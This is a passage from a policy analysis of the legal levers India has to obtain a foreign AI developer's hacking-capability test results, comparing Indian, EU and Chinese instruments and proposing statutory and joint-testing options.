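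Blocking the model would hurt the developer more than a fine. If India accounted for 2% of the company's turnover, a figure chosen only for illustration, a block would cost it $400 million a year, or 4,000 times CERT-In's maximum fine. The developer might well send a summary of its tests to avoid that. But the government would have to order internet providers, app stores and the cloud company to cut off the model, and justify the disruption to the bank in Mumbai, whose software would stop working.

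| Instrument | Addressee | What officials could demand | Sanction | Would it work on this developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY advisory today | Intermediaries | Anything, as a request | None for ignoring the letter | No |
| Draft Second Amendment Rules | The developer, if it is an intermediary | Steps that explain existing due diligence, so not hacking tests | Loss of immunity, or up to ₹1 lakh (about $1,000) | No |
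| CERT-In demand | Any person | The hacking tests, arguably | Up to a year in prison and ₹1 crore (about $100,000) | Not without staff or assets in India |
| Section 69A | Internet providers, app stores, cloud company | A block, but no documents | Loss of Indian sales | Yes, at a high cost to Indian users |
| Data protection law, from May 2027 | The developer, for its users' data | Records about personal data | Up to ₹250 crore (about $25 million), and blocking after two fines | Only if it also mishandles data |
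| Reserve Bank guidance | The bank in Mumbai | Whatever the bank's contracts allow | Supervisory pressure on the bank | It might lose one customer |
| EU AI Act | The developer, through its European representative | Test results and access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover ($600 million), or withdrawal from the market | Probably |
| Chinese filing rules | The developer, before a public launch | An assessment that is mostly about content | No launch, or blocking | It would probably stay out of China |

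The European fine, equal to about eleven days of the company's turnover, is 6,000 times CERT-In's. If the developer refused to pay, the Commission would have the same trouble as India in an American court. But the Commission is in a better position because it can order the model off a market the company can hardly do without, and because large developers usually have subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers in Europe that they want to keep. The representative also makes evasion harder.

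The developer could not launch the model in China without first submitting a file to officials. But the required tests cover little about hacking, and the best-known American developers have stayed out of the Chinese market, so the Chinese government would probably know no more about the model than the Indian government would.

In practice, the developer would probably send India its published safety report and perhaps offer CERT-In a briefing. India might eventually get to test the model itself, as it did with Mythos, on terms that the company and the American government had accepted. This access is useful because an agency that can run its own tests depends less on the developer's word. But it came from negotiation, and the same officials in Washington could withdraw it.

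### What a statute could add

A statute could require every developer above a set threshold to appoint a representative in India before offering a model there. Foreign companies that sell online services to Indian consumers already accept a similar duty to register for the goods and services tax, even if they have no office in the country. CERT-In had much less success with providers of virtual private networks. Its 2022 directions require them to record customers' details and keep them for five years, and ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark and others removed their Indian servers rather than comply. Their customers pay for privacy, so keeping such records would damage the product. A frontier developer that wants to sell to Indian banks and ministries has more reason to comply.

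Parliament could also require any company that offers a model in India to disclose its test results, which would settle whether a refusal made abroad breaches Indian law. The fine for refusing could be a share of the company's turnover. If the company did not pay, Indian customers and resellers would withhold the fine from their payments to it. This would not work for a free chat app, whose users make no payments.

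Sanctions between a trivial fine and a complete block might improve enforcement the most. A regulator could stop a developer from signing up new Indian customers, bar it from public contracts, or suspend only its newest model. The developer's growth would suffer, but a bank in Mumbai that relied on an older model would keep its loan assistant. Because these measures would harm India less than a complete block, the developer would have more reason to believe that the government would use them.

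Joint testing with other countries would address India's weak bargaining position more directly. A developer can refuse one government, but would find it awkward to refuse India, Britain and several others jointly requesting the same tests. Joint testing would also spare the developer from repeating the work for each government. Indian testers could contribute attempts to bypass safeguards in Tamil or Hindi, and trials against the software that Indian banks and power companies run. Such an agreement does not need a statute, but a statute could make it an offence to leak a developer's results, and partners would probably want that assurance before sharing anything sensitive.

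An Indian statute could not make an American court collect a fine, let an inspector into a data centre in Texas, or override American export controls. If the US government classified the details of a model's hacking ability or restricted their export, even a willing developer could not send them to the Indian government, and an Indian regulator that fined the developer would be punishing it for obeying its own government. A statute would also come too late for any model whose weights people had already downloaded.

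The ministry may not want such broad powers. In early November its officials told the news agency PTI, whose report Free Press Journal carried, that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", and backed stricter rules from sector regulators. They were discussing the telecoms regulator's draft guidelines, which would require service providers to adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious AI incidents. Those duties would fall on Indian telecoms companies, which could pass some of them to a foreign supplier by contract but could not order it to reveal what its model can do.
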